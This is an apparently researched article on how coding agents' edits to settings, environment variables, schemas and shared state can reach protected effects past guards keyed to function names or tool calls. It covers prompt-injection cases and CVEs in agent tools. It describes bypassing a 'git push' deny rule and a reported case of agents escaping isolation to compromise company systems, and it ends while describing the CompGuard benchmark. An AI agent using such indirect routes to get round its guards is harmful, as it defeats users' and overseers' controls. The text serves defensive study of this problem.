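# Tracking harmful influence through data flow in code changes made by AI agents

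## What does it mean for an agent's edit to do harm through data?

An AI coding agent is a language model that works on software by calling tools that open and write files, run commands, change settings and alter databases. A surrounding program, the harness, runs the model and carries out its calls. Since these agents often work close to live systems, developers add guards, which are checks that allow an action, block it or send it to a person for approval.

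Many safeguards identify what to block by name. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes permission systems, including Claude Code's, that compare the text of a command with stored patterns or ask the user to approve it. A company can similarly forbid an agent to edit or call a dangerous function. But what a function does also depends on the data it reads when it runs, and much of that data is stored outside the code, in settings files, environment variables and database tables. An agent that changes this data can change what the function does without editing or calling it.

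This problem predates AI. Denning observed in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) that most access controls govern immediate access to an object without accounting for the paths information can take afterwards. Information flow control, the field that addresses this problem, supplies most of the vocabulary for describing what an agent's edit can reach.

### A refund service and five edits

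Suppose an online shop runs a small refund service. A file, `limits.yaml`, holds a setting called `max_refund` with the value 100, in euros. An environment variable, which is a named value that a program receives from the system it runs on, is called `PAYMENTS_MODE` and holds either "test" or "live". In test mode the service simulates a payment and no money moves. The function at the centre is short:

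```
def refund(order):
    if order.amount <= max_refund:
        pay(order.account, order.amount, PAYMENTS_MODE)
```

The shop's guard forbids the agent from editing or calling `refund` or `pay`. The payment is the protected effect, the outcome that the agent must not cause or change.

This arrangement is ordinary. The Twelve-Factor App's *III. Config*, part of a set of guidelines for building web services, recommends environment variables for settings that differ between installations, because staff can change them without changing any code. According to the payment company Stripe's *API Reference*, the key sent with a request determines whether the request runs live or in a sandbox, so changing one stored value can turn a test payment into a real one.

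Now let the agent make one of five edits:

- **E1** raises `max_refund` in `limits.yaml` from 100 to 10,000.
- **E2** switches `PAYMENTS_MODE` from test to live, on a copy of the service that the shop keeps for trials. (For the other four edits the service is live already.)
- **E3** converts the `amount` column of the orders table from euros to cents.
- **E4** rewrites the account number in an order record that several programs share.
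- **E5** changes the colour of log messages, a setting that also sits in `limits.yaml`.

None of these five edits changes the code of `refund` or `pay` or calls either function, so a guard that checks only for those two names lets them all through. When a customer later asks for a refund, the service calls `refund` as usual, and the results differ.

| Edit | Carrier | Without the edit | With the edit |
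|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | `max_refund` | Refuses a refund of 2,500 euros | Pays 2,500 euros |
| E2 | `PAYMENTS_MODE` | Simulates a refund of 60 euros | Pays 60 euros |
| E3 | `amount` column | Pays 0.80 euros on an order of 0.80 | Pays 80 euros on the same order |
| E4 | Account number in the order record | Pays 60 euros to the customer | Pays 60 euros to someone else |
| E5 | None | Pays 60 euros to the customer | Pays 60 euros to the customer |

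The carrier is the setting, variable, schema, file or record through which an edit reaches the protected effect. Four of the edits have a carrier, but E5 does not, even though it changes the same file as E1, perhaps two lines further down. The file name is therefore not enough to tell whether an edit is harmful.

E3 does harm even though every part of the program still works as written. After the conversion, the database holds 80 for an order of 0.80 euros. Because 80 is under the limit of 100, the function passes it to `pay`, which still takes euros. The service now refunds 100 times the value of any order up to one euro, and refunds nothing for larger orders because they exceed the limit. Edits can also combine. With both E1 and E3, the service would refund 10,000 euros for an order of 100 euros.

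### Control flow and data flow

Programmers distinguish control flow, which instructions run and in what order, from data flow, how values pass from where a program writes them to where it reads them. GitHub's *About data flow analysis*, from the documentation for the code-scanning tool CodeQL, presents data flow as a graph. The nodes are the parts of a program that carry values, and an edge joins two nodes if a value may pass from one to the other. An `if` statement has no node because it carries no value and only determines which instructions run next.

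In the refund service, three edges run into the call to `pay`, from the account, the amount and the mode. E2, E3 and E4 each change a value that travels along one of these edges. In E1, the number 10,000 goes into a comparison that determines whether `pay` runs, and is never passed to `pay` itself, so an edit to data changes the control flow. Denning called this kind of influence an implicit flow, and ordinary taint tracking tends to miss it.

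A ban on editing or calling `pay` restricts the agent's own actions, but not the values `pay` reads when another program calls it. K. J. Biba made a similar distinction for military computers in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). A direct threat is a write into a protected object, and a check can judge it by looking only at who is writing and to what. An indirect threat supplies data or procedures that the protected program later uses. Biba compared the two to attacking someone with a knife and poisoning their food. To catch an indirect threat, a check needs to know, at each access, where the information originated and what path it took.

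Biba also gave three conditions for a good guard, or reference monitor: it checks every access, nobody unauthorised can alter it, and it provably enforces its policy. The shop's guard could meet all three and still allow E1 to E4. The fault would lie in its policy, which names two functions but doesn't cover what they read.

### Labels and what may flow where

To follow data along a path, a system needs some record of where the data came from. One such record is a label, a mark on a value, file or process that records its origin or who may see it. Denning's model gives every object, from a single variable to a whole file, a security class, and a relation between the classes determines which flows are allowed. In *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, Sandhu calls this relation "can flow" but remarks that "may flow" might be more fitting, since the relation expresses permission.

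Two labels are enough for the refund service, T for trusted and U for untrusted. Trusted data may flow to untrusted places, and untrusted data may not flow to trusted ones. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, write the order as T ⊑ U. They also give the usual rule for combining data. If a program computes *z* from *x* and *y*, then

ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*),

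where ℓ stands for the label and ⊔, the join, is the lowest label to which both inputs may flow. Since T ⊔ U = U, one untrusted ingredient makes the product untrusted. If the shop multiplied an order total from its own ledger by a percentage that the agent had written, the refund would carry the label U.

The ordering has to be transitive, meaning that if A may flow to B and B to C, then A may flow to C. Denning argued that a policy allowing both steps but prohibiting the direct flow would be inconsistent, because a program that copies *a* into *b* and then *b* into *c* has in effect copied *a* into *c*. In the shop, if the agent's data may flow into the order record and the order record may flow into the payment, then the agent's data may flow into the payment. To protect the payment, the shop has to block one of the first two flows.

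Kolluri and colleagues attach a policy to each tool that an agent can call. The policy sets the highest label permitted for each argument and for the context in which the agent decided to make the call. We can apply the same scheme to `pay` by requiring T for the account, the amount, the mode and the decision to pay, and labelling everything the agent writes U. After E2, the call fails the check because the mode is untrusted and U may not flow to T. E3 and E4 fail on the amount and the account. E1 fails on the decision if the system labels decisions as well as values. E5 passes if each setting has its own label. With one label for all of `limits.yaml`, the new log colour would make `max_refund` untrusted too, and refunds would stop.

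Authors differ on whether high integrity goes at the top or the bottom of the order. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep data from one request to the next, puts untrusted data at the bottom, so combining values lowers their integrity. Biba's model also has high integrity at the top. Sandhu pointed out that the choice is only a convention, and that inverting the order does not change which flows the system allows.

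### Integrity and confidentiality

Labels can describe two properties of data, confidentiality and integrity. Zhou and colleagues define confidentiality by the question "who may observe this data?" and integrity by "what sources influenced this data?". In Sandhu's example of a payroll system, confidentiality keeps employees from finding out the boss's salary, and integrity keeps them from changing their own.

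All four harmful edits to the refund service are failures of integrity, because the agent's influence reaches a place where it should not be, though no secret is revealed. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) describes a confidentiality problem, in which a compiler has to read part of a research code whose contents must not reach the language model. The mathematics for keeping secrets from flowing out is nearly the same as for keeping untrusted influence from flowing in, with the direction reversed.

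Harm through an agent's edits is mostly a matter of integrity, but it can also involve confidentiality. Suppose a shop sends its customer list to an accountant every night, and an agent changes the accountant's address in a settings file. The edit breaches integrity by corrupting a trusted value, and the resulting harm is that the customer list is disclosed to the wrong recipient.

### Where a harmful edit comes from

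The most ordinary cause is a mistake, and E3 could easily be one. Stripe's *Supported currencies* instructs developers to give amounts in a currency's minor unit, so 10 US dollars is written as 1000 and 10 Japanese yen as 10. An agent might sensibly convert a table to cents to match such an interface, and the harm would come from one function that still expected euros. Small edits like this are also easy to approve without close scrutiny. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the example of a change to a default timeout or to a program's data storage format, which looks minor in review but affects many modules.

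An outsider can also cause an edit through prompt injection, which means planting text in material an agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. For instance, a customer's complaint might contain a sentence telling the agent to raise the refund limit. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explains the weakness in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. In SQL injection, an attacker enters a database command in a form field, and programmers can prevent this by keeping commands and data separate. A language model has no such separation because it processes everything as one sequence of text to continue, so the NCSC thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

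Developers also can't simply tell agents to ignore instructions they come across. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, describe an agent that has to summarise a bug report, finds that the report depends on another and decides to summarise both. This is useful, but mechanically it resembles an attack. They distinguish the two by where the new input came from and how far it changes the task.

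Current models resist many known injections. Zhou and colleagues tested four models on the workplace-messaging part of AgentDojo, a test set of agent tasks with planted attacks, and all four withstood all 105 attacks without any flow policy. The researchers then simulated the worst case by making sub-agents carry out the planted text directly. Up to 42 per cent of the injections succeeded without a policy, depending on the model, and none succeeded with one. However, the policy also reduced the number of tasks Claude Opus 4.7 completed under attack, from 523 of 735 to 351. The experiment covered messages and tool calls, not settings files, but it suggests that a model's resistance to familiar attacks is a poor guide to how much damage follows once an attack works.

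The remaining origin is the model's own aims, when these differ from what its developers or users want. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers, warns that agents may exploit the systems meant to confine them. It cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents, during internal evaluations with reduced safeguards, got around their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at OpenAI and at the AI company Hugging Face. It is hard to tell from the outcome whether those agents had aims of their own or were just carrying on with a task, so a guard has to act without knowing which.

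E1 sets the limit to 10,000 whichever of these caused it, but the cause matters when deciding what to label. Kolluri and colleagues trust the model that plans the agent's work and distrust only the outside data it reads. That suits prompt injection. But if the agent made E3 by mistake, having read nothing suspicious, the new amounts would count as trusted and the service would pay them out. The position paper treats the model as untrusted too, and calls for the same protection against manipulation, error and misaligned objectives. For a shop that worries about all three, this is the safer choice, and it means labelling everything the agent writes as untrusted.

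### Three ways of stating the rule

Three rules can define what untrusted data must not do. Taint tracking marks what the agent wrote, carries the mark to everything computed from it, and forbids marked data from reaching `pay`. Noninterference requires that payments stay the same whatever the agent writes, so it also covers control flow that depends on the agent's data. A taint-tracking guarantee leaves this out, as *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes of one existing defence. Noninterference with declassification or endorsement keeps the same requirement but allows stated exceptions. Declassification lets secret data become less secret, and endorsement lets untrusted data count as trusted, for example a new refund limit that the finance department has approved.

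## How do settings, environment variables, schemas and shared state carry an edit to an effect?

To apply any of these three rules, a developer has to know the paths along which an agent's data can travel. Every path has the same basic form. The agent writes a value somewhere, and another program later reads it and acts on it without checking who wrote it. That program has permission to do something the agent is not allowed to do.

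Each of the four harmful edits to the refund service uses a different class of carrier.

| Class of carrier | Edit | When the service reads it | Why the service trusts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | E1, the refund limit | When it starts, or at each request | Only the shop's developers used to change settings |
| Environment variable | E2, the payment mode | When it starts | Whoever starts a program normally has authority over it |
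| Schema | E3, the unit of `amount` | At each refund | Its programmers fixed the unit when they wrote the code |
| Shared state | E4, the account number | At each refund | The shop's own programs write the order records |

The classes overlap, since a settings file can define environment variables and a database table can hold settings. They differ mainly in which assumption fails once an agent can write to the carrier (last column).

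### Settings

`max_refund` is a number, so a bad value can at worst let the wrong payments through. Many development tools also have settings that hold a command or the location of a program. *Config Files That Run Code*, by SafeDep, a company that sells protection against malicious software packages, lists seven such tools, including the editor VS Code, the coding agents Claude Code and Gemini CLI, and the package manager npm. Some run the command when a developer installs packages or runs tests, others when someone opens the folder or starts an agent session. Whoever writes such a setting chooses which code runs, even though the edit changes only data.

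In December 2025 the security researcher Ari Marzouk disclosed more than 30 flaws in AI code editors and assistants, including Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code and JetBrains Junie. According to The Hacker News, 24 have numbers in the CVE catalogue, the public register of security flaws. In one group, planted text leads the agent to change an editor setting that holds the location of a helper program, such as the one that checks PHP code. The editor later runs whatever program the setting points to. Another group uses workspace files, which hold the settings for multi-folder projects.

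Here the agent is the writer and the editor is the trusted program. When editors gained these settings, the person changing them was nearly always the developer. According to Marzouk, makers of AI editors treat the old features as "inherently safe because they've been there for years" and leave the underlying editor out of their analysis of possible attacks.

The settings flaws also depended on the agent writing project files without approval, which the products allowed by default. Cursor versions before 1.3.9 required approval when the agent edited an existing hidden file but not when it created one, according to *CVE-2025-54130* (2025), an entry in the database of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The agent could therefore create an editor settings file without approval in a project that had none. Version 1.3.9 fixed this. Anthropic addressed the comparable problem in Claude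 Code by adding a security warning.

Git, the version-control program that coding agents use to track changes, has settings of the same kind in every repository. In September 2026 the firm Manifold Security published eight flaws, all involving these settings, in seven command-line agents. *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it* (Heaton, 2026) explains that one performance setting holds a command that Git runs to find out which files have changed. Agents call Git at startup to learn the current branch and the latest changes, and Git then runs the command with the developer's privileges. The command runs without an approval prompt and outside the sandbox, the restricted environment that normally confines an agent's commands. In Claude Code and Hermes Agent, it ran before the user had agreed to trust the folder.

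According to OpenAI's description of the flaw in its agent Codex, in Debian's *CVE-2026-19592*, an ordinary clone of a repository doesn't copy the local settings, so an attacker has to deliver the folder itself with those settings intact, for example as an archive. This also helps explain why Git trusts the settings. Each clone starts with fresh ones, so any changes to them should come from the person working on that machine. An archive breaks this assumption, and so would an agent with permission to write to the repository's settings.

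The command can run without the language model taking part. OSV's *CVE-2026-72718* (2026) reports that in goose, an open-source agent, the command ran before the program had contacted a model, from a Git process that goose's tool permissions did not cover. A related flaw in the desktop version of Codex involved Git's filters, which are programs that convert files as Git stores or retrieves them. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-19593* says that the user only had to open the folder to trigger it. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) classifies this flaw as external control of a system or configuration setting, a label that would fit most of the cases above. A researcher reported the flaw to OpenAI in June, and OpenAI has since issued an update.

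Heaton gives the state of the fixes when Manifold retested on 1 September 2026:

| Agent | State |
|---|---|
| goose | Fixed in 1.44.0 |
| Codex CLI | Fixed in 0.131.0 |
| Cursor CLI | Fixed |
| Claude Code | One path fixed in 2.1.196, another still open in 2.1.252 |
| Hermes Agent, Qwen Code, Grok Build | Open |

Heaton found no report of anyone exploiting these flaws, but attackers have exploited other settings files, including some that do get copied when a repository is cloned. SafeDep describes a worm called Miasma, active in June 2026, that affected 121 repositories. In one of them, it added ordinary-looking settings files for several tools in a change titled as a routine dependency update. The malicious program was stored elsewhere in the repository, and the settings files contained only a short command to start it.

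This class of flaw tends to come back after a repair. *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026) points out that VS Code closed its version in 2021. Anthropic changed Claude Code's startup in November 2025 so that Git would not run before the trust question, but Manifold later found that the old behaviour had returned. A likely reason is that Git's settings take effect wherever an agent starts Git, so a developer can reintroduce the flaw with a harmless-looking line of code. Corgea's *GitHub Copilot CLI* describes a flaw of the same class found in that tool earlier in 2026, where the settings belonged to a second repository nested inside the project folder.

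Other programs that an agent calls bring their own settings. GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) records that Claude Code could trigger code in the settings of the package manager Yarn just by checking Yarn's version. Even a setting meant as plain data can end up in a command. According to another advisory in GitLab's database, Claude Code before version 1.0.105 built a command that included the email address from Git's settings, so text in the address field could change what the command did. This makes it hard to separate dangerous settings from harmless ones by what they are supposed to contain.

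### Environment variables

When a process starts a program, it passes the program a copy of the environment variables' current values. Programs treat these values as coming from whoever operates the machine, which is often reasonable, but the starting process may have read them from a file. GitLab's *CVE-2025-61260* (2026) describes how Codex CLI, up to version 0.23.0, loaded an environment file and a settings file from the project folder without asking the user. Anyone who could write to that folder, including an agent in an earlier session, could influence the next run.

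Settings can also determine which environment variables a program receives. According to Datadog Security Labs, a project's Codex settings file can define a helper program, give it fixed environment values and name variables that Codex should forward from its own process. A guard that watched only for changes to the environment would miss values that arrive through the settings file.

Some environment variables determine which code runs. The search path lists the folders where the operating system looks for a program when another program calls it by name alone. A change to that list, or to the contents of a listed folder, can make a call to `git` start something other than Git. Library-loading variables name shared libraries that the system loads when a program starts, so a permitted program can run different code under its usual name and privileges.

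A flaw in Cursor could make it run the wrong program without anyone changing the variable. In July 2026 The Hacker News (2026) reported that when Cursor loaded a project on Windows, it looked for Git in several places, including the project folder. If the folder contained a program with the right name, Cursor could run it. The founder of Mindgard, the firm that found the flaw, thought the more likely cause was that Cursor asked Windows for `git` without giving a full location, so Windows used its search order to find the program. Mindgard had reported the flaw in December 2025, and seven months later Cursor had not released a patch.

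Credentials usually affect how much damage an edit can do, not whether it takes effect. Developers often keep keys and passwords in environment variables, and a program normally passes these variables to any program it starts. In the goose flaw, the command that Git ran inherited the user's keys for AI providers and could read them. In the shop, the agent might be allowed to edit a test script that has no access to payments. If an employee then ran the script from a session that held the live payment key, the agent's code could move money.

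`PAYMENTS_MODE` only selects between two behaviours that the programmers had already written, and contains no code or secrets. Agents also have mode switches, some of which control their own safeguards. A flaw in Claude Code, made public in March 2026 and since fixed by Anthropic, involved the setting for its permission mode. Claude Code read this setting from several files, including one in the repository. OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (2026) states that it did so before deciding whether to ask the user to trust the folder. A file in an untrusted folder could therefore affect whether Claude Code asked the user to trust that folder.

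### Schemas

A schema describes the structure of data, such as which fields a record has and what type of value belongs in each. Programs use schemas to check and interpret data, so editing a schema or a reference to one can have an effect even if no stored value changes.

In the simplest case, a file's reference to its schema triggers a network request. A file in JSON, a common text format for settings and data, can give the web address of its schema, and many editors download the schema to check the file and suggest completions. Cursor did this by default before version 0.51.0. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-49150* (2025), an agent under an attacker's influence could write a JSON file that made Cursor send a request to an address the attacker controlled, without confirmation from the user. The request could also include other data the agent had access to. The agent only wrote a file, which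 it had permission to do, and the editor sent the request. Marzouk's December disclosure lists the same class of vulnerability in Roo Code, Junie, GitHub Copilot, Kiro and Claude Code.

Cursor's fix turned off schema downloads. In *Lack of JSON support due to CVE-2025-49150*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user complains that this also removed completions and other help for basic project files. VS Code instead has a setting that limits downloads to a list of trusted domains. This keeps the feature, but the agent must not be able to change the list.

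An edit to a database or message schema can do harm by changing what a value means. In E3, for example, the table and the function `refund` no longer use the same unit. CrowdStrike's security software caused an outage in July 2024 because of a similar mismatch between two parts of one system, in the number of fields in a record.

CrowdStrike's security software runs partly in the Windows kernel and receives frequent updates to its detection rules. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes such an update as "configuration data; it is not code or a kernel driver". In February 2024 the company introduced a new type of rule. Its written definition listed 21 input fields, but the code that fed data to the rules supplied only 20.

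For about five months the mismatch had no effect, because every rule of this type accepted any value in field 21 and the sensor never had to read it. On 19 July a new rule required a specific value there. The program that validates new rules approved it because the program checked the rule against the definition, which had 21 fields, and not against the 20 values the code would supply. When a sensor tried to read the missing value, it read past the end of the list and crashed the computer.

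The shop could make a mistake similar to the validator's if, after E3, it checked only that every amount is a positive number and that the column has the type its new schema requires. The data would pass because the check compares the data with its description and leaves out the function that will use it. The shop's error would also be harder to notice than CrowdStrike's, where a missing field made computers crash at once, because payments in the wrong unit look normal until someone compares them with the orders.

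CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs and added a check on the length of the list. It also began testing each field with specific values and releasing new rules in stages.

### Shared state

Shared state is any stored data that several programs use, including scratch files, caches, database rows and the files that one stage of a build passes to the next. A program usually accepts such data without checking it because it comes from inside the same system. In E4, the order record is in the shop's own database, and the refund service cannot determine which program last changed the account number.

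The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025 followed a path of this kind through several stages. Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic for other companies' websites, and one of its services estimates whether each request comes from a person or a bot. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, traces the failure to a change in database permissions:

1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions so that database users could see descriptions of some tables to which they already had access.
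2. A query that ran every five minutes asked for the columns of a certain table without specifying which database it meant. Where the change had taken effect, the answer now included the same columns a second time, from another database.
3. The query's results went into a file of traits that the bot-detection model uses, and the file became more than twice as long.
4. Cloudflare distributed the file to its whole network. The software that handles traffic had room for 200 traits and normally used about 60, and the new file exceeded the limit.
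5. The software failed, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages.

Core traffic was largely back to normal by 14:30. Nobody had edited the traffic software or the bot-detection model, and Prince rules out an attack. The permission change was sensible in itself, as part of an effort to make database access more secure. A reviewer who looked only at that change would have had to know about the query, the file and the limit to foresee the result.

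An older version of Cloudflare's traffic software kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who used the score to block bots would have turned away many genuine visitors. This is closer to E1 than the crash is, because the program takes the wrong branch and no error message reveals it. Cloudflare later planned to check configuration files that its own systems generate as strictly as input from users.

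Coding agents that work side by side share state in a less visible way. Many tools give each agent its own Git worktree, a separate working folder attached to a common repository. *Git worktrees are not an isolation boundary for coding agents* (Chaplinsky, 2026) shows that worktrees share settings and hooks (scripts that Git runs at certain moments, such as when someone commits a change). An agent can install a hook from its own worktree, and Git will run it the next time the developer commits in the main folder. The agent can also change the email address on the developer's future commits. The post appears on the site of Fletch, which makes a tool for coding agents and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but the behaviour is part of Git's normal design. Chaplinsky's measurements suggest that a properly isolated clone needs no more resources than a worktree.

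The language model can also be the trusted reader. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 142 studies, describes how an agent's surrounding software collects source files, settings, instruction files and error messages for the model to read. Some systems add notes from earlier sessions, known as agent memory. Jha and colleagues observe that this material can affect every later action. If an agent wrongly noted in one session that the finance department had approved a limit of 10,000 euros, it might make E1 in the next session and regard the edit as authorised.

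An agent has some reason to rely on its own notes, since they save it from working everything out again. But a note may be based on a planted instruction or a misunderstanding, and the agent can't tell this from the wording alone. *Claude Code Agent Security Risks*, a risk rating by the security vendor Adversa AI, criticises Claude Code for keeping memory between sessions without integrity checks.

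### The delay between an edit and its effect

Any of these carriers can produce the effect in a different process, session or build from the edit. A running program keeps the environment variables it started with, so E2 takes effect only when someone restarts the service. E1 takes effect when a customer next asks for more than 100 euros, which might be that afternoon or weeks later. A Git hook runs at the next commit. At Cloudflare, 23 minutes passed between the permission change and the first errors on customers' traffic, and at CrowdStrike the faulty definition was in use for months before a rule exposed it.

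A test soon after the edit can therefore give false reassurance. If the shop tested a 60-euro refund after E1, it would see the correct result. CrowdStrike stress-tested its new type of rule and then released several updates without trouble, all of which left the field unused.

The delay also separates the edit from the harmful action. A guard has no payment to examine when the agent raises the limit. The refund service makes the payment later, at a customer's request and with its normal permissions, possibly days after the agent has finished its work. A label can connect the two events only if it lasts as long as the setting does.

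Even people who are looking for the cause can have trouble finding it. At Cloudflare, only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so every five minutes the query could produce either a good file or a bad one. The network recovered and failed again, and the engineers initially suspected an attack. More than three hours after the permission change, they stopped the bad file from spreading.

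## Do guards keyed to functions and tool calls miss such edits?

Guards for coding agents come in three common kinds, and each bases its decision on different information.

A review rule applies to named functions or code paths. Examples are the shop's ban on editing or calling `refund` and `pay`, or a rule that a colleague must approve any change in the `payments` folder. Such a rule checks the name or location of what the agent is trying to change against a list.

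An allow or deny list applies to the agent's tool calls. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code first checks the rules that block a call, then those that require the user's approval, then those that allow it. Since the rules for shell commands match text, an agent can get past a ban on `git push` by putting an option between the two words. Anthropic therefore warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program".

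A scanner inspects one tool at a time, usually before anyone installs it, and looks for malicious code in that tool.

E1 passes the review rule. It also passes the scanner, which rightly approved the file-editing tool earlier. The list on tool calls checks the most relevant information, since the call contains the file name and the new number. But someone has to know that `max_refund` controls payments and write a rule for it. Without that rule, the list treats E1 like any other edit to `limits.yaml`, such as E5.

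### How coding agents treat configuration files today

Current products protect some configuration files, but mainly their own. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can by default edit files and run commands in the project folder without approval, while an operating-system sandbox blocks network access and writes elsewhere. Inside the folder, only `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` are read-only. Users can have a reviewer agent handle approval requests, but it only evaluates actions that already need approval, so it would not review an edit to `limits.yaml`.

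Cursor also lets agents change project files without approval, except for configuration files "like workspace settings". Older Cursor documentation describes these as files that configure the editor or its command-line tool. On that reading, the exception doesn't cover a shop's refund limit. Cursor warns that if a program reloads whenever its files change, an agent's edit may take effect before anyone can review it.

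In Claude Code, the answer depends on the permission mode. Manual mode requires the user's approval for most edits, while another mode accepts all edits in the working folder. Since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions start in auto mode. Anthropic explains that in this mode a second model reviews actions in the user's place, though some actions skip this review. The second model is supposed to block anything that goes beyond the user's request, so it might stop E1 if nobody had mentioned refunds. But it treats the working folder as trusted by default, and Anthropic says that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety. Stricter rules apply to protected paths, which include `.git`, `.claude` and the settings folders of common editors.

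Some products also protect the project's own configuration. UiPath's agent Delegate asks before it writes to files such as a Dockerfile or a GitHub workflow, and users can add their own patterns. A sample profile in OpenAI's *Permissions* denies Codex access to `.env` files, where many projects keep their environment variables. The shop could add `limits.yaml` to a list like this, but only if someone had already worked out what the file controls.

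A rule about a file also has to cover every route to it. A University of Vermont guide to Claude Code distinguishes two routes, the agent's built-in file tools and the shell with all the programs it starts. Claude Code's edit rules cover the file tools and the shell commands it recognises, but not scripts that open the file themselves. Anthropic recommends the sandbox to cover those scripts. In the Cursor forum thread *Cursor updated my .env*, a user's `.env` file changed despite being protected. A reply explains that the protection doesn't stop terminal commands, which the agent can run without approval if the user has enabled "Run everything".

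Claude Code also has a few rules for known carriers. If a user has allowed `npm test`, the permission still holds when the command first sets one of a few environment variables that Anthropic considers safe, but not when it sets any other. Claude Code also asks before running a command that changes the search path, and before running one that moves to another folder and uses Git there, because that folder's hooks could run. Claude Code would therefore ask before running a pre-approved command that sets `PAYMENTS_MODE` on the same line. The rules don't help if the agent writes the value to a file that the service loads later.

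### The precedent from memory safety

Security researchers met a similar problem twenty years ago. In languages such as C, a bug can let an attacker overwrite parts of a program's memory. Most attackers at the time overwrote control data, the stored addresses that determine which instruction runs next, so many defences protected control flow. In *Non-Control-Data Attacks Are Realistic Threats*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2005) exploited known bugs in several widely used kinds of server without changing any control data. They gained the same privileges as they would have by using those bugs to hijack control flow.

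One target was a web server with a setting that tells it which folder holds the programs visitors may run and keeps them from running anything else. After the researchers overwrote this setting in memory, the server started a command shell through its ordinary function for running such programs. In another attack, they changed a variable that recorded whether a user had logged in. The password check failed, but the server's own `if` statement then read the variable and let the user in. For this demonstration, they made the server skip a checksum test that a complete attack would have had to pass. The changed variable plays the same role as `max_refund` in E1.

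Chen and colleagues found these attacks harder to build than the usual ones. An attacker has to know what each value means to the program, and their own attempt on the mail server Sendmail failed because they did not know it well enough. The overwritten value also has to stay in memory until the program uses it. These obstacles do little to protect the refund service, because a coding agent can read the source code, and often has to for its normal work, and a settings file keeps its contents until someone changes them. Chen and colleagues noted that the lifetime of configuration data is hard to shorten, and suggested encrypting it or making it read-only in memory.

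Castro, Costa and Harris proposed a more general answer in *Securing software by enforcing data-flow integrity* (2006). Their method has three steps:

1. Before the program runs, an analysis works out, for each instruction that reads a value, which instructions may have written that value.
2. While the program runs, a table records which instruction last wrote to each place in memory.
3. At each read, an added check looks up the last writer and stops the program if the analysis did not list it.

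If *W*(*r*) is the set of permitted writers for a read *r*, and last(*m*) is the instruction that last wrote to memory location *m*, then *r* may read *m* only if

last(*m*) ∈ *W*(*r*).

In the paper's example, based on the login attack, only two lines may write to the login variable: the one that sets it to 0 at the start and the one that sets it to 1 after a successful login. If an oversized network packet spills into the variable, the instruction that stored the packet was the last to write to it, so the next read fails the check. The method caught both the login attack and the one on the web server's folder setting.

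The analysis may list extra writers but never omits a real one, so it never stops a correct program. It can miss an attack, for example when data in one field of a record spills into the next field. Programs that use the processor heavily took about twice as long on average. A lightly loaded web server took 0.1 per cent longer to respond, and its peak throughput fell by 23 per cent.

This check, applied unchanged to the refund service, would let E1 through. After the edit, the last instruction to write `max_refund` in memory is the one that loads the settings file, and that instruction is supposed to write it. Unlike Chen and colleagues, the agent needs no bug to change the data, because it uses a file that the service is meant to read. To catch E1, the check would have to list the people and programs permitted to set the value, such as the finance department, and track who wrote it in the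 file.

Data-only attacks remain a problem in memory safety itself. The survey *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses* (Chong, 2025) concludes that they can do as much damage as hijacking control flow and that they still lack an adequate defense.

### Why checking the call graph could not suffice

A call graph records which functions in a program may call which others, so a developer could use it to check that only approved functions can reach `pay`. The refund service has the same code, and so the same call graph, whether the limit is 100 or 10,000. A check that uses only the call graph must therefore either accept the service after E1 or also reject the service as the shop normally runs it.

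Watching the calls as they happen adds little. After E1, `refund` calls `pay` for an order of 2,500 euros, which it would not have done before, but the same call occurs in every legitimate refund. E4 does not change the sequence of calls at all, and only the account number differs.

Chen and colleagues made the same point about intrusion detectors that monitor a program's system calls (its requests to the operating system). They thought a detector that also examined the calls' arguments could catch the attack on the web server, but not the one on the login variable, which changes no arguments. In the shop, a check on the arguments of `pay` might flag 2,500 euros as unusual. It would have no basis for flagging the account number in E4, which looks like any other.

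### The CompGuard study

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents*, provide the most direct test of guards on coding agents. The two researchers, who work at Google, built a set of test tasks and a defence called CompGuard. They describe the agent's workspace as a state

*S* = ⟨*F*, *E*, *M*⟩,

where *F* is the files, *E* the environment variables and *M* the agent's chat memory. Each action *a* at turn *t* produces a new state, *S*ₜ₊₁ = δ(*S*ₜ, *a*ₜ). The tools never call each other. One tool leaves something in the state, and another picks it up later.

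In the main example, one tool has no network access. It checks configuration files and writes a report to a scratch file. A second tool sends summary files to a team's web address but is not allowed to read files that hold credentials. If the agent runs the first tool and then uses the second to send the scratch file, the credentials leave the machine, although each tool did only what it was built to do.

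The tests consist of 560 tasks, 360 of them harmful. The core harmful set has 280 chains, 35 for each of eight classes of harm. The other 80 harmful tasks involve prompt injection, harm that appears only in a later automated build, or one agent delegating to another. The 200 harmless tasks involve either ordinary development work or diagnosing faults in a cloud system. The harmless development tasks use the same 32 tools as the harmful chains. A tool that posts test results to Slack in one task sends database credentials in another, so no guard can tell the two apart by the tool's name.

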